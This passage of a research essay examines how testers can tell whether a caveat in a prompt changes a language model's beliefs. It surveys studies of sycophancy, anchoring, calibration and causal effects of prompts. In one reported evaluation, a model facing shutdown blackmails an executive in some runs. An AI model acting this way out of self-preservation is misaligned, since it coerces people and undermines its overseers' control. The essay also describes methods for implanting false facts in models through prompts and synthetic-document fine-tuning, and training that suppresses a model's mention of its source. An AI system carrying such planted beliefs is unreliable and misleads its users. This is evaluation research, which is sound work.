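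A caveat may therefore have changed the model's prediction even if its choice stays the same. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) used agents' reports and activations to estimate what they took to be true in text-based grid worlds, and concluded that some failures come from how agents turn information into action, not from missing information. If the shipment's probability falls to 0.39 and the model still buys a replacement, a tester can state that probability in a new prompt. If the model buys the replacement again, the fault lies in how it makes the decision.

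### False facts in a prompt and in training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran most of the tests on the list in one study, *Believe It or Not*. They tried three methods of making Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts, one at a time, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The first was a system prompt, the most persuasive of 20 that Claude wrote for each fact. The second was fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true. The third, editing the weights directly, did poorly throughout.

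One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when they actually use 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. They used another model to classify each response as consistent with the false fact or the true one. The effects of prompting and fine-tuning both carried over to all three kinds of question, though the most implausible facts were harder to establish.

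The researchers challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false, asking them to find the error in a text that contained the claim, or having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it unless it was wildly implausible. Giving a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B more time to reason made almost no difference.

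In a control experiment, the researchers told the model to pretend that a false fact was true. It also did well on direct questions, but it dropped the fact when told to scrutinise its reasoning. A model that answers consistently with a caveat may therefore only be pretending that the caveat is true. For a shop that only wants sensible forecasts, pretending that "right 60% of the time" is true may be good enough, provided the model keeps it up for the whole conversation.

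The pressure tests also put prompting at a disadvantage. One used the instruction "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". A model that accepts a fact only because an earlier instruction supplied it may drop the fact because it is following the later instruction too. The facts were also false, so giving them up was the right response to a good argument. A true caveat about a tracking service doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training, so the model might be less likely to drop it.

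Even fine-tuning didn't make the models consistent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Challenges with and without evidence

Whether a model should change its answer when challenged depends on what the challenge contains. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses the term "factual sycophancy" only for unsupported movement toward a user's mistaken belief, and treats revising an answer in response to good information as desirable. A caveat test needs both challenges that offer good information and challenges that offer no support, such as "Are you sure? I think it's late", which should barely move the answer.

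The second kind of question has a computable answer. Suppose the user adds that another, independent service reports the shipment as on time, and that this service is right 80% of the time whether or not a shipment is late. This lowers the log-odds of "late" by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A model that starts from 0.39 should go to 0.14, and one that starts from 0.79 should go to 0.49. A locally compliant model that first answered 0.39 might now answer 0.49, which would show that it is still using 0.79 as its estimate.

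Two models can also give the same answer and rightly react differently to the same new evidence. Someone who starts with no idea how biased a coin is should predict heads with probability 0.5 after 1 head in 2 tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head should raise the first prediction to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51. In their coin experiments, Li and colleagues call this resistance to change the weight of a belief, and measure it as the number of new observations that the old prediction is worth.

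In one experiment, nine open-weight models received the results of 64 tosses, either written out or summarised as counts, followed by 16 new tosses. The weight a model gives the first results, measured in tosses, should be 64 in both forms. It ranged from 20 to 53 for the written-out tosses and from 9 to 151 for the summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote down the counts as part of their reasoning, the weight was between 58 and 67 in both forms.

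Many caveats state a rate, and the weight of a stated rate depended on the question. No amount of new evidence changed the answer to one question, but for another question with the same correct answer, the stated rate carried the same weight as 54 observations. A tester who finds that a caveat withstands a challenge should therefore repeat the challenge with a differently worded question.

### Ten thousand facts and a rule about citing

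Fine-tuning on synthetic documents requires a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document, and then tested it on facts that were not in the training data.

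On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The trained model also used the new facts in implied questions and numerical estimates nearly as often as models trained on a single fact, except for events after its training data ended. Belief was weaker under challenge. After two rebuttals in which the user claimed to have checked authoritative references, the trained model still asserted the false fact in 47% of conversations. The original model did so in 0.6%, but the other conversations include both those in which it gave way and those in which it never accepted the fact.

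The belief rate has a similar problem. A response counts only if it acts on the fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt as its source, even in the chain of thought. In a separate test, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the fact in 30% of responses, but only 8% of responses did so without naming the source. The rule therefore scored nearly three quarters of the responses that acted on the fact as failures.

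The rule suits Sutradhar and Roger's purpose, which is to study how a model behaves when it takes something false about the world as its own knowledge. A response that begins "the provided facts state" may come from a model that is repeating a claim without believing it. But people can cite a source for something they believe, as when someone says they got a train's departure time from a timetable. For caveats, the rule would count against the best possible response, which is a forecast of 0.39 that cites the service's poor record.

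The result can depend on the choice of rule. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on new facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without citing them at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that the larger model was mostly following the tag. That may be right, but the model would also produce these numbers if it believed the facts and more often said where it had read them.

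They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on the fact without ever citing it. This raised the belief rate further, and the share of conversations in which the belief survived two rebuttals rose from 47% to 55%. As they acknowledge, the training could have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing how much it believes the fact, so the model's silence about the tag is no longer good evidence of belief. The rebuttal test is less affected because its judge assesses the model's final conclusion.

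It would be more informative to report separately how often the model acts on the statement and how often it cites it. The citation judge is also imperfect. One published response that counted as a success contains the phrase "as per the given account" in its reasoning, after a question that itself referred to "this account".

Sutradhar and Roger also tested a choice with serious consequences. In a simulated office, Qwen3.6-27B, trained in both ways, read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs, and in 8 of 120 when the tag stated that the situation was real, which isn't a clear change. But without the statement, the model had called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was little doubt to remove. Because the warranted shift may be close to zero, we can't tell from the similar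 blackmail rates whether the statement affected what the model takes to be true.

### Counting words about falsehood

Because the training had targeted what the model writes, Sutradhar and Roger also looked at its activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation in the middle of the network into the words it makes the model more likely to output. At each layer, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were related to falsehood, such as "wrong", "mistaken" and their Chinese equivalents.

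When the original model had just finished reading a false fact in the tag, the count averaged 0.534 per layer, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. In the model trained on many facts, the counts were 0.013 for a false fact and 0.010 for a true one. Models trained on a single false fact had a count of 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for other false facts, so the lens seems to detect something specific to what a model has learned to accept.

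Sutradhar and Roger had fitted the lens to the original model, so its readings of the retrained models might have been wrong. Fitting a new lens to each model didn't change the result. But in another check, the count for false statements in the system prompt outside the tag fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the retrained ones. The training seems to have made the models less likely to register falsehood in a system prompt generally, not only for facts that the tag presents as true.

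The count was also a poor guide to which facts would survive the two rebuttals. Before the reinforcement learning, the rank correlation between count and survival was 0.03. Afterwards it was −0.37, meaning that facts with higher counts survived less often.

Slocum and colleagues had found nearly the opposite result for prompted facts, using a different read-out. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the activations, to separate true from false statements about general knowledge. These probes classified most prompted false facts as true, whereas the lens showed clear signs of falsehood when the original Qwen3-8B read one. The studies used different models, and a persuasive prompt of several paragraphs may have a stronger effect than a bare sentence in a tag.

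Slocum and colleagues trained stricter probes by including implanted facts among the examples. These probes could tell most of the false facts from true ones, missing only the most plausible facts that the model had learned from documents. But the probes may have relied on something other than disbelief, since one that the researchers examined responded partly to signs of hypothetical scenarios and unusual text.

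Neither tool would work unchanged for the tracking service. A source that is right 60% of the time isn't false, so there may be no words about falsehood to count. The tester would need a probe for the probability that the shipment is late, trained on prompts that change that probability in other ways, such as by varying the share of shipments that usually arrive late. If the caveat's effect carries over, the probe's reading should fall when the prompt says the source is right 60% of the time instead of 90%, even if the prompt then asks only about refunds.

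## Probabilities that move without new evidence

A tester can think a caveat changed a model's prediction when the model only repeated the caveat, but can also mistake a real change in the probabilities for a reasoned update. Text irrelevant to the answer can change the probabilities too, as the passages that steered models' everyday decisions did.

Suppose the 60% figure lowers the probability of "late" from 0.79 to 0.65. The model may have discounted the tracking report, but by less than it should have. The estimate may have moved toward 60 just because that number appeared in the prompt. The warning may have led the model to write as a more careful adviser would, which changes only the figure it reports. Or the model may have treated the warning as a general request for caution and lowered every figure alike.

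### Scoring every answer from 0% to 100%

Anchoring is psychologists' term for the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a number from a wheel of fortune and then asked what percentage of the United Nations' members are African countries. The median estimate was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65. The wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so its number should not have changed the estimates at all.

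Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measures the same effect in a model's token probabilities. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write two prompts that differ only in the number. Each mentions a roulette wheel that landed on 10 or 65, asks whether the true percentage is larger or smaller than that, and asks for a best guess.
2. Score all 101 answers from "0%" to "100%" by adding up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens.
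3. Normalise the scores so that the 101 probabilities sum to 1.
4. Take the expected value, which is each percentage times its probability, summed over all 101.
5. Subtract the expected value after the low number from the one after the high number.

Suppose the expected value is 31 after the low number and 42 after the high one. The shift is 11 points, or a fifth of the 55 points between the low and high numbers. This ratio is called the anchoring index, and for the people in 1974 it was 20/55, or 0.36.

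The full distribution also shows whether a model copies the number in the prompt or shifts its estimates toward it. A model that copies the number a fifth of the time and otherwise answers as usual has an index of 0.2, and so does a model that moves each estimate a fifth of the way toward the number. Only the copying model's distribution has a spike at exactly 10% or 65%.

Valencia-Clavijo asked five more questions about the United Nations, first with the numbers 10 and 65 and then with other pairs 55 points apart. Most shifts were in the expected direction, though Llama-2-7B sometimes shifted the opposite way. The median shift across models was about 7 points for the original pair. The study tested six models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, so its method is now more useful than its results.

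### Sixteen versions of the prompt

The study also estimates how much the number contributes compared with the rest of the prompt. It divides the prompt into four fields: the scene with the wheel, the question about larger or smaller, the request for a guess, and the number itself. Each field can be present or absent, which gives 16 versions. Eight of them lack the number, and each of those has a partner that differs only in containing it. For any one answer, the number's contribution is the average over these eight pairs,

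β = (1/8) Σ [ln P(answer | S and the number) − ln P(answer | S)],

where S runs over the eight subsets of the other three fields. This is a Banzhaf value, a measure that comes from the study of voting power. A β of 0.69 means that the number typically doubles the answer's probability. With only four fields, a computer can score every version, so the value is exact.

Valencia-Clavijo then averages β over all 101 answers and subtracts the average for the low number from the average for the high one. Prompts without the number are identical in both conditions, so they cancel, and the difference measures how much likelier percentages in general become when 65 replaces 10. If 65 makes the high percentages likelier and the low ones less likely by the same factor, the average may not change even though the estimate has moved. GPT-Neo-125M's estimates could therefore often rise with the higher number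 even though this measure fell. To explain a shift in the estimate, a tester would do better to look at β for each answer separately.

The significance tests also need careful interpretation. They compare the log-probability of each answer under the two numbers and treat the 101 differences as a sample. Valencia-Clavijo calls the resulting p-values conditional diagnostics, because the scores come from the same pair of prompts and aren't independent observations. Scoring half-percentages such as "34.5%" as well would make the result look more certain, even though the model had answered no more questions. The tests also use the scores from before normalisation. If the higher number made every percentage 10% likelier, the tests would show a highly significant effect even though the normalised distribution hadn't changed. For a claim about anchoring in general, the sample size is the number of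 questions, which is only five.

### Anchoring in newer models

Newer models still anchor on irrelevant numbers. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six human biases in management decisions. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans. On average, an irrelevant number moved answers toward it by 16% of the answer scale, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. The effect appeared in every model and ranged from 11% in Qwen3 with reasoning to 20% in Claude Haiku without reasoning.

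More reasoning didn't reduce anchoring, but the test covered only a modest range. Claude went from no reasoning tokens to an average of about 600, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 whether Kraishan allowed it 1,024 or 8,192. An instruction to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five items. The reduction was only about a tenth of the effect, and with so few items it could be chance (p = 0.057). This may be another case where restating something helps a little.

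Anchoring can also affect models that grade other models' work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt included details of an earlier evaluation. According to the paper, this isn't the effect of the earlier score alone, because the prompt contained other new text.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, better isolate the effect of the number. They put a sentence about a slot machine, containing a number, before each of 100 estimation questions with nine possible answers. The control prompt replaces the number with a string of X's of the same token length. All four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, moved toward the number on average. The shift was largest in the instruction-tuned Qwen, at 14% of the range of options for low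 numbers and 20% for high ones. In the base Llama it was about 4% for both.

### Inside the network

Owusu and colleagues then looked for the connections through which the number has its effect. They ran a model on the control prompt, kept the activations along a small set of connections, and replaced those along all other connections with activations from the prompt containing the number. If the model still favored the correct answer over the anchor about as strongly as on the control prompt, that set accounted for most of the number's effect.

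The top 5% of connections for low numbers and the top 5% for high numbers overlapped by about two thirds, and each set worked nearly as well for the other kind of number. The sets transferred less reliably between base and tuned models. For low numbers in the base Qwen, the model's own top connections recovered 92% of the effect, while those found in the tuned version recovered 29%.

One would expect the same pathway to serve both directions if the model were drawn toward whatever number it had read. But the study used only irrelevant numbers. A model might also use this pathway to process a number from a trustworthy report. If so, a tester couldn't tell from the pathway's activity whether an update was justified.

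Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found that the anchoring effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acts mostly before the middle layers. Owusu and colleagues also found it in early layers in Llama but in later layers in Qwen, so an intervention designed for one model may miss it in another.

Huang and colleagues also tested remedies for anchoring. They count a question as anchored if the effect is statistically significant and larger than a fixed threshold. The table shows the share of anchored questions in two instruction-tuned models.

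| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Request to "think carefully and cautiously" | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| An extra turn to refine the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuning on unanchored answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Setting a standard before answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The request for care is the most like a caveat of these, and it didn't help. The small increases could be chance, since there were only about 100 questions. Asking the model to set a standard for its answer first lowered the total in Llama but not in Qwen, where opposite changes on two types of question cancelled out. Qwen's share fell from 43.3% to 34.5% on questions that first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the number, and rose from 35.0% to 50.0% on questions where the number was irrelevant.

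The 11 models anchored on between 22% and 61% of the questions, and the two reasoning models did so least often. But those two differ from the others in much more than reasoning. Kraishan compared reasoning models with closely related models, or with the same model with reasoning turned off, and found that the reasoning models were no better at resisting the six biases.

### Roles and audiences

Giving a model a role can change the confidence it reports while its performance stays about the same. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen et al., 2025) tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on sets of ten science questions. Each model predicted how many questions a given persona would get right and, in a separate prompt, answered them as that persona. The predicted scores were higher for an expert than for a layman, but the actual scores were about the same.

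The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prediction prompt described a person called A, either an expert or a layman, and the model had to estimate how many questions A could answer. A low estimate is sensible for a layman and is wrong only as a forecast of the model's own score when it plays one.

Xu and colleagues' prompts about race, gender and age avoid this problem because they tell the model "you are" a person of a particular race, gender or age and ask how many questions "you" can answer. Llama and Claude still predicted lower scores when told they were women than when told they were men, though their accuracy barely changed. GPT-4o's predictions hardly differed.

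The aim of reassuring the reader can matter as much as the role. In an informal experiment, a user asked GPT-4o how likely it is that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, will be solved before 2040. Each prompt named a researcher or a policymaker as the audience, and half of the prompts added that the model was trying to reassure that person. Over eight separate conversations per condition, this addition raised the forecast by nearly 30% for both audiences. The choice of audience made little difference.

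A reader's need for comfort is not evidence about the future of AI research, so the forecast should not have risen. But the model may only have followed its instructions and reported a more reassuring number. The tester could check this by asking it, in the same conversation, to choose between bets on the same event. If its choices still fit the lower forecast, only the reported figure has changed. With one question and eight runs per condition, the experiment illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

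When the user repeated the question within a conversation, the forecasts also changed, falling in the prompts with reassurance and rising in the others. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) measured stated confidence over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell, from about 87% to 78% on open-ended questions, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. A tester who asks for a forecast, adds a caveat and asks again in the same conversation may therefore be measuring the effect of asking twice. The tester can avoid this by using separate conversations, or control for it by repeating the question without the caveat.

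### Lowering every figure alike

Models are often overconfident, so a prompt that lowers all their probabilities can improve their calibration without helping them tell likely events from unlikely ones. Here are four invented forecasts of whether a shipment will be late, with two possible responses to a warning about overconfidence.

| Shipment | Late? | Original forecast | Every forecast lowered by 0.25 | Selective change |
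|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| B | no | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| C | yes | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| D | no | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | | 0.275 | 0.2125 | 0.0725 |
| AUC | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Half of the shipments were late, but the original forecasts average 0.75. Lowering each forecast by 0.25 brings the average to the correct 0.50. It also improves the Brier score by 0.0625, the square of the 0.25 by which the average was too high. But shipment B, which arrived on time, still has a higher forecast than shipment C, which was late. The AUC, the chance that a late shipment has a higher forecast than a punctual one, therefore stays at 0.75. In the last column the average is also 0.50, but the forecasts now separate the late shipments from the others. A tester who reported only the average, or only the improvement in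 the Brier score, could mistake the uniform change for better judgement.

The uniform change would help a shop that reorders goods whenever the forecast exceeds 0.60, because the shop would make fewer unnecessary orders. It may even be the right response to "you are overconfident", since that statement doesn't identify the worst forecasts. But a caveat about the tracking service should change only the forecasts that rely on the service, so a uniform change is the wrong response to it.

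A model becomes less confident in its own answer when that answer is presented as the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this effect to improve calibration by up to 26%. The answer is the same whoever gives it, so the drop in confidence reflects no new evidence about whether the answer is right.

One check is to compare how the model's confidence changes on easy and hard questions. Xu and colleagues developed a method that asks a model, before it answers a set of questions, how many it can answer. With Llama-3-70B, this reduced the calibration error from 47.0 to 16.7 percentage points on expert physics, where the model was right about a third of the time. On college biology, where it was right 90% of the time, the error rose from 1.4 to 17.1. The method reduced overconfidence on the hard questions but apparently caused underconfidence on the easy ones.

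GPT-4o did better on two sets of open-ended questions. On the easier set, its average confidence went from 77% to 75%, and its accuracy was 74%. On the harder set, its average confidence fell from 87% to 25%, and its accuracy was 31% to 36%. The model evidently distinguished the hard set from the easy one, but these averages can't show whether its confidence was lower on the questions it got wrong within each set.

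The tester should make this comparison in log-odds, because the same cut of 1.12 in log-odds lowers a forecast of 0.99 only to 0.97 but one of 0.70 to 0.43. GPT-4o's result still holds in log-odds, where its average confidence fell by about 0.1 on the easier set and by 3.0 on the harder one.

### Scoring against outcomes

A tester who has the true answers can check whether a shift made the model more accurate, provided the score measures the right thing. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 passages. Some prompts gave an error count that was two too high, and others gave one that was two too low. Between these versions, which differ by four errors, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two older models from the same companies changed their reported counts by 3.3 to 3.7 errors, and two Gemini models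 changed theirs by about 0.2.

The prompt presents the number as a fact about the passage, so a model has some reason to trust it, and the effect isn't pure anchoring. When the prompt gave the correct number, GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right count rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the actual errors, which matters more, stayed near 0.20. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt claimed there were six, it reported the same error and five that didn't exist.

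Both Gemini models gave steady answers, but they reported too few errors whatever the prompt said. A tester who checked only whether the number changed their answers would have overrated their accuracy.

Checking which answers were right also shows how much of the variation in confidence is useful. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers well on 100 trivia questions, with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for two models. But equivalent ways of asking about the same answers changed the confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If a caveat lowers stated confidence by 0.05 and doesn't change the AUC, its effect is no greater than rewording the confidence question could produce.

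### Swapping in an uninformative number

Many forecasts have no known outcome yet. The tester can then keep the number and change where it comes from. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, designed such a test for models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each question has a known numerical answer. The prompt mentions a number that is 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, and attributes it either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. For each kind of source,

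index = ln(estimate after high / estimate after low) / ln(high number / low number).

Suppose a river is 900 kilometres long, so the two numbers are 600 and 1,350. If a model estimates 850 and 950 when the numbers are random, the index is 0.14. If it estimates 680 and 1,200 when they come from a reference source, the index is 0.70. Jhang calls the difference, here 0.56, source selectivity. A model whose estimates move toward any number, regardless of its source, would have about the same index for both sources and a selectivity near zero.

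Selectivity can also be low because the model already knows the river's length and rightly ignores both numbers, so the test works best on questions the model can't answer exactly. Less copying also doesn't guarantee better answers. In another of Jhang's experiments, a smaller response scale made answers match the cue in the prompt much less often, but moved them further from the correct Bayesian values.

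The tracking caveat needs a check of this kind, because lowering the service's stated accuracy from 90% to 60% lowers the forecast whether the model updates properly or is pulled toward the stated figure. The tester can keep the accuracy at 90%, add that 60% of the shop's customers are returning customers, and then change only the customer figure to 90%. Any difference between the two forecasts comes from the number.

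Another option is to state the same facts as error rates, so that the service is wrong 10% or 40% of the time. The less reliable service now has the larger number, so the pull raises the forecast while a proper update still lowers it. Suppose the log-odds of "late" fall by 1.3 with the original wording and by 0.7 with the error rates. If the pull is equally strong in both versions, the update accounts for half the sum of the two falls, or 1.0, and the pull for half their difference, or 0.3. With the original wording alone, the model would appear to make nearly three quarters of the warranted update of 1.79, when it actually makes a little over half.

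## What a prompt does and does not intervene on

A tester who lowers the tracking service's reliability from 90% to 60% in a prompt and sees the forecast fall can conclude that the edit caused the fall. The edit intervened on the model's input, but it probably changed more than the service's reliability, which was all the tester meant to change. It usually isn't an intervention on the shop that the prompt describes, because the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out and may fill it in differently when the figure changes.

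### Receiving a complaint and causing one

We condition on a value when we estimate what is likely given that someone has observed it, and we intervene on it when we estimate what would follow if someone set it from outside. Suppose again that 30% of the shop's shipments arrive late, and that a customer complains with probability 0.60 after a late delivery and 0.10 after an on-time one. If a complaint comes in, the probability that the shipment was late is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72. If the manager instead picks a customer at random and talks them into complaining, the probability stays at 0.30. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(late | complaint) is 0.72 and P(late | do(complaint)) is 0.30. They differ because lateness normally influences whether a customer complains, and the manager's intervention removes that influence.

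A tester who decides which prompt to send intervenes on the model's input. Nothing about the question or the user determines whether the caveat is there, so any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the edit. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) treats this effect formally, holding the model's weights fixed and taking properties of the output, such as its topic or style, as the outcome. A company that compared logged conversations with and without caveats would only be conditioning on the caveat, and the answers might differ because users who add caveats also ask harder questions.

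The claim about the effect of a single idea is weaker, because any edit to a prompt changes several things at once. Yang, Levy and colleagues point out that "the effect of reliability" doesn't specify one prompt to compare.

### Sunny days and fairy tales

A small example shows why the claim about the described world fails. *A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) assumes that a writer first has a context in mind, then writes an opening, then a continuation that depends on both. In the paper's example, people talk only about the weather or fairy tales, and 75% of conversations are about the weather. The three possible openings are equally common.

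| Opening | Share of these conversations that are about the weather |
|---|---|
| "It is raining" | 90% |
| "It is a lovely sunny day" | 85% |
| "It is a sunny day" | 50% |

A tester prompts a model with "It is a sunny day". How often should the continuation be about the weather? There are two formulas, each summed over the possible contexts:

P(continuation | opening) = Σ P(context | opening) × P(continuation | opening, context)

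P(continuation | do(opening)) = Σ P(context) × P(continuation | opening, context).

The first formula gives 50%, because half of the conversations that start this way are about the weather. The second formula gives 75%, because it describes a world where someone forces every conversation to start with these words, which wouldn't change what people wanted to talk about. A model that learns to predict text learns the first formula, and this is appropriate because an opening is a clue to what follows. It would be a mistake to read the 50% as the result of imposing the opening.

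A caveat can act as a clue in the same way. Suppose the prompt doesn't state how often shipments arrive late. A model might assume 30% when the service is right 90% of the time and 40% when it is right 60% of the time, because a shop with a poor tracking service may be badly run in other ways too. With the 60% figure, the probability of "late" after a report is then

(0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.50.

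The model discounted the report in full and also changed its assumption about the shop. A tester who expected 0.39 would wrongly conclude that it had made only three quarters of the warranted shift in log-odds. The tester could detect the changed assumption by using the prompts without a report, which the model would answer with 0.30 and 0.40.

### A model's own words as evidence

Once a model has written a sentence, that sentence becomes part of the text it continues. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead a model that treats everything in its context as an observation.

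In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who always knew where the prize was, so in the records the chosen box always contains the prize. The model then has to choose without information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. After conditioning on that choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the chosen box, although the chance is still one half.

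Let θ be the hidden fact, a the choice and o whatever the model observes afterwards. If the model reads its choice as an observation, its updated probability is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "proportional to". If it treats the choice as its own intervention, the middle factor drops out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) measures what an expert's choice would reveal about the hidden fact. The model's own choice reveals nothing about it.

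The same formulas apply to words. Suppose a model correctly gives "late" a probability of 0.39 and then happens to write "It probably came late". Suppose also that the people whose text it learned from usually knew the facts, and wrote that sentence about 90% of late shipments and 20% of on-time ones. If the model treats its own sentence as though one of them had written it, the probability rises to (0.39 × 0.9)/(0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.2), or 0.74, without any new information.

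Averaging over many replies hides this error. A model that imitates those people writes the sentence in 47% of its replies. In the other 53%, the same reasoning lowers the probability to 0.07. The average over all replies is still 0.39, but every user gets a forecast that is far too confident.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler that has to find the best of five slot machines by imitating an expert. When the gambler treated its own past choices as observations, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three runs it settled on a wrong machine. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more machines at first and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each run.

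The error is small if the rest of the text already reveals the hidden fact. In principle, training can also remove the error if an expert states, at each point in the model's own transcript, what they would have done there. Ortega and colleagues analysed models that only predict, and feedback on a chatbot's own replies may weaken the effect. A model's own text can also influence it without causing an error. For example, a chain of thought that works out 0.18/0.46 gives the model a result it may not have had before. But a model that repeats an earlier answer in the same conversation doesn't independently confirm it.

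### Conditioning on text that someone wrote

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) builds a general account of prompting on this idea. It compares the process that collects a model's training text to a camera pointed at the world. A prompt specifies what the camera has recorded, and the model infers what state of the world would most likely have produced the recording. Prompting therefore conditions the model on some text having been observed, never directly on a fact.

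On this account, the sentence "the service is right 60% of the time" shows the model that somebody wrote it. The writer could be an auditor, an annoyed customer or the author of an exercise on Bayes' rule, and each suggests a different kind of service.

Text about a later event can change what a model infers about earlier ones. If we learn that people will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. The inference also depends on the information the model already has. In another of their examples, a prompt states that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might infer that he returned home to family. A model with the information that he grew up there might infer that there has been an earthquake. More information changes what a model infers from an edit, so we can't expect better models to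 stop making such inferences.

A serious objection is that instruction-tuned models no longer just predict text. Feedback training rewards replies that people rate highly, even when those replies are unlikely continuations of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether their account is the best one for such models, and Alabdulmohsin and Steiner's measurements support that doubt. At temperature 1, text from large base models was on average about as predictable as human text, but text from instruction-tuned models was more predictable, even when the models only had to continue the opening of an article. A tuned model may also obey a warning without inferring anything about who wrote it.

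The objection is a good reason not to read a tuned model's probabilities as estimates of what people would write. But experiments on simulated shoppers and survey respondents show that tuned models still infer unstated background from a prompt.

### Forty products at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested whether a model could stand in for shoppers in a pricing experiment. They took 40 products from Walmart's website, including a 12-pack of Coca-Cola at $8.26, and set 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. For each product at each price, they asked GPT-4o mini 50 times whether a customer who sees it in a grocery store would buy it. They put similar questions to 1,000 people from a representative US sample and excluded nine who failed attention checks.

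The people bought less as the price rose. GPT-4o mini's demand curve was an inverted U, with purchases becoming more likely as the price rose, then less likely. The curve kept this shape when the researchers left out the price of zero, which is rare in real shops and so probably rare in the training data.

They also had the model fill in details that the prompt left open. When the stated price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date. These associations make sense in ordinary data, because an expensive product is often sold in an expensive shop, but not in an experiment, where a new price tag can't change what the customer paid last month.

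The imagined details could explain both halves of the curve. Customers have reason to avoid a cheap product about to expire, and a high price looks normal next to equally high competing prices. But the researchers asked about these details in separate prompts, so their results show that the model makes these associations, but not how much each one contributed to the curve. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) found the same inverted U with GPT-4o and a further cause at the lowest price, which the model treated as an input error in its reasoning.

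Gui and Toubia trace the problem to the prompt. A sentence such as "The product is priced at $12" can be read as a question about what customers do when the price happens to be $12, or about what they would do if an experimenter set it to $12. The correct answers differ, so a model that receives the same text for both questions will get at least one of them wrong. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the text doesn't specify which question the tester meant.

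### Why more detail can distort the answers

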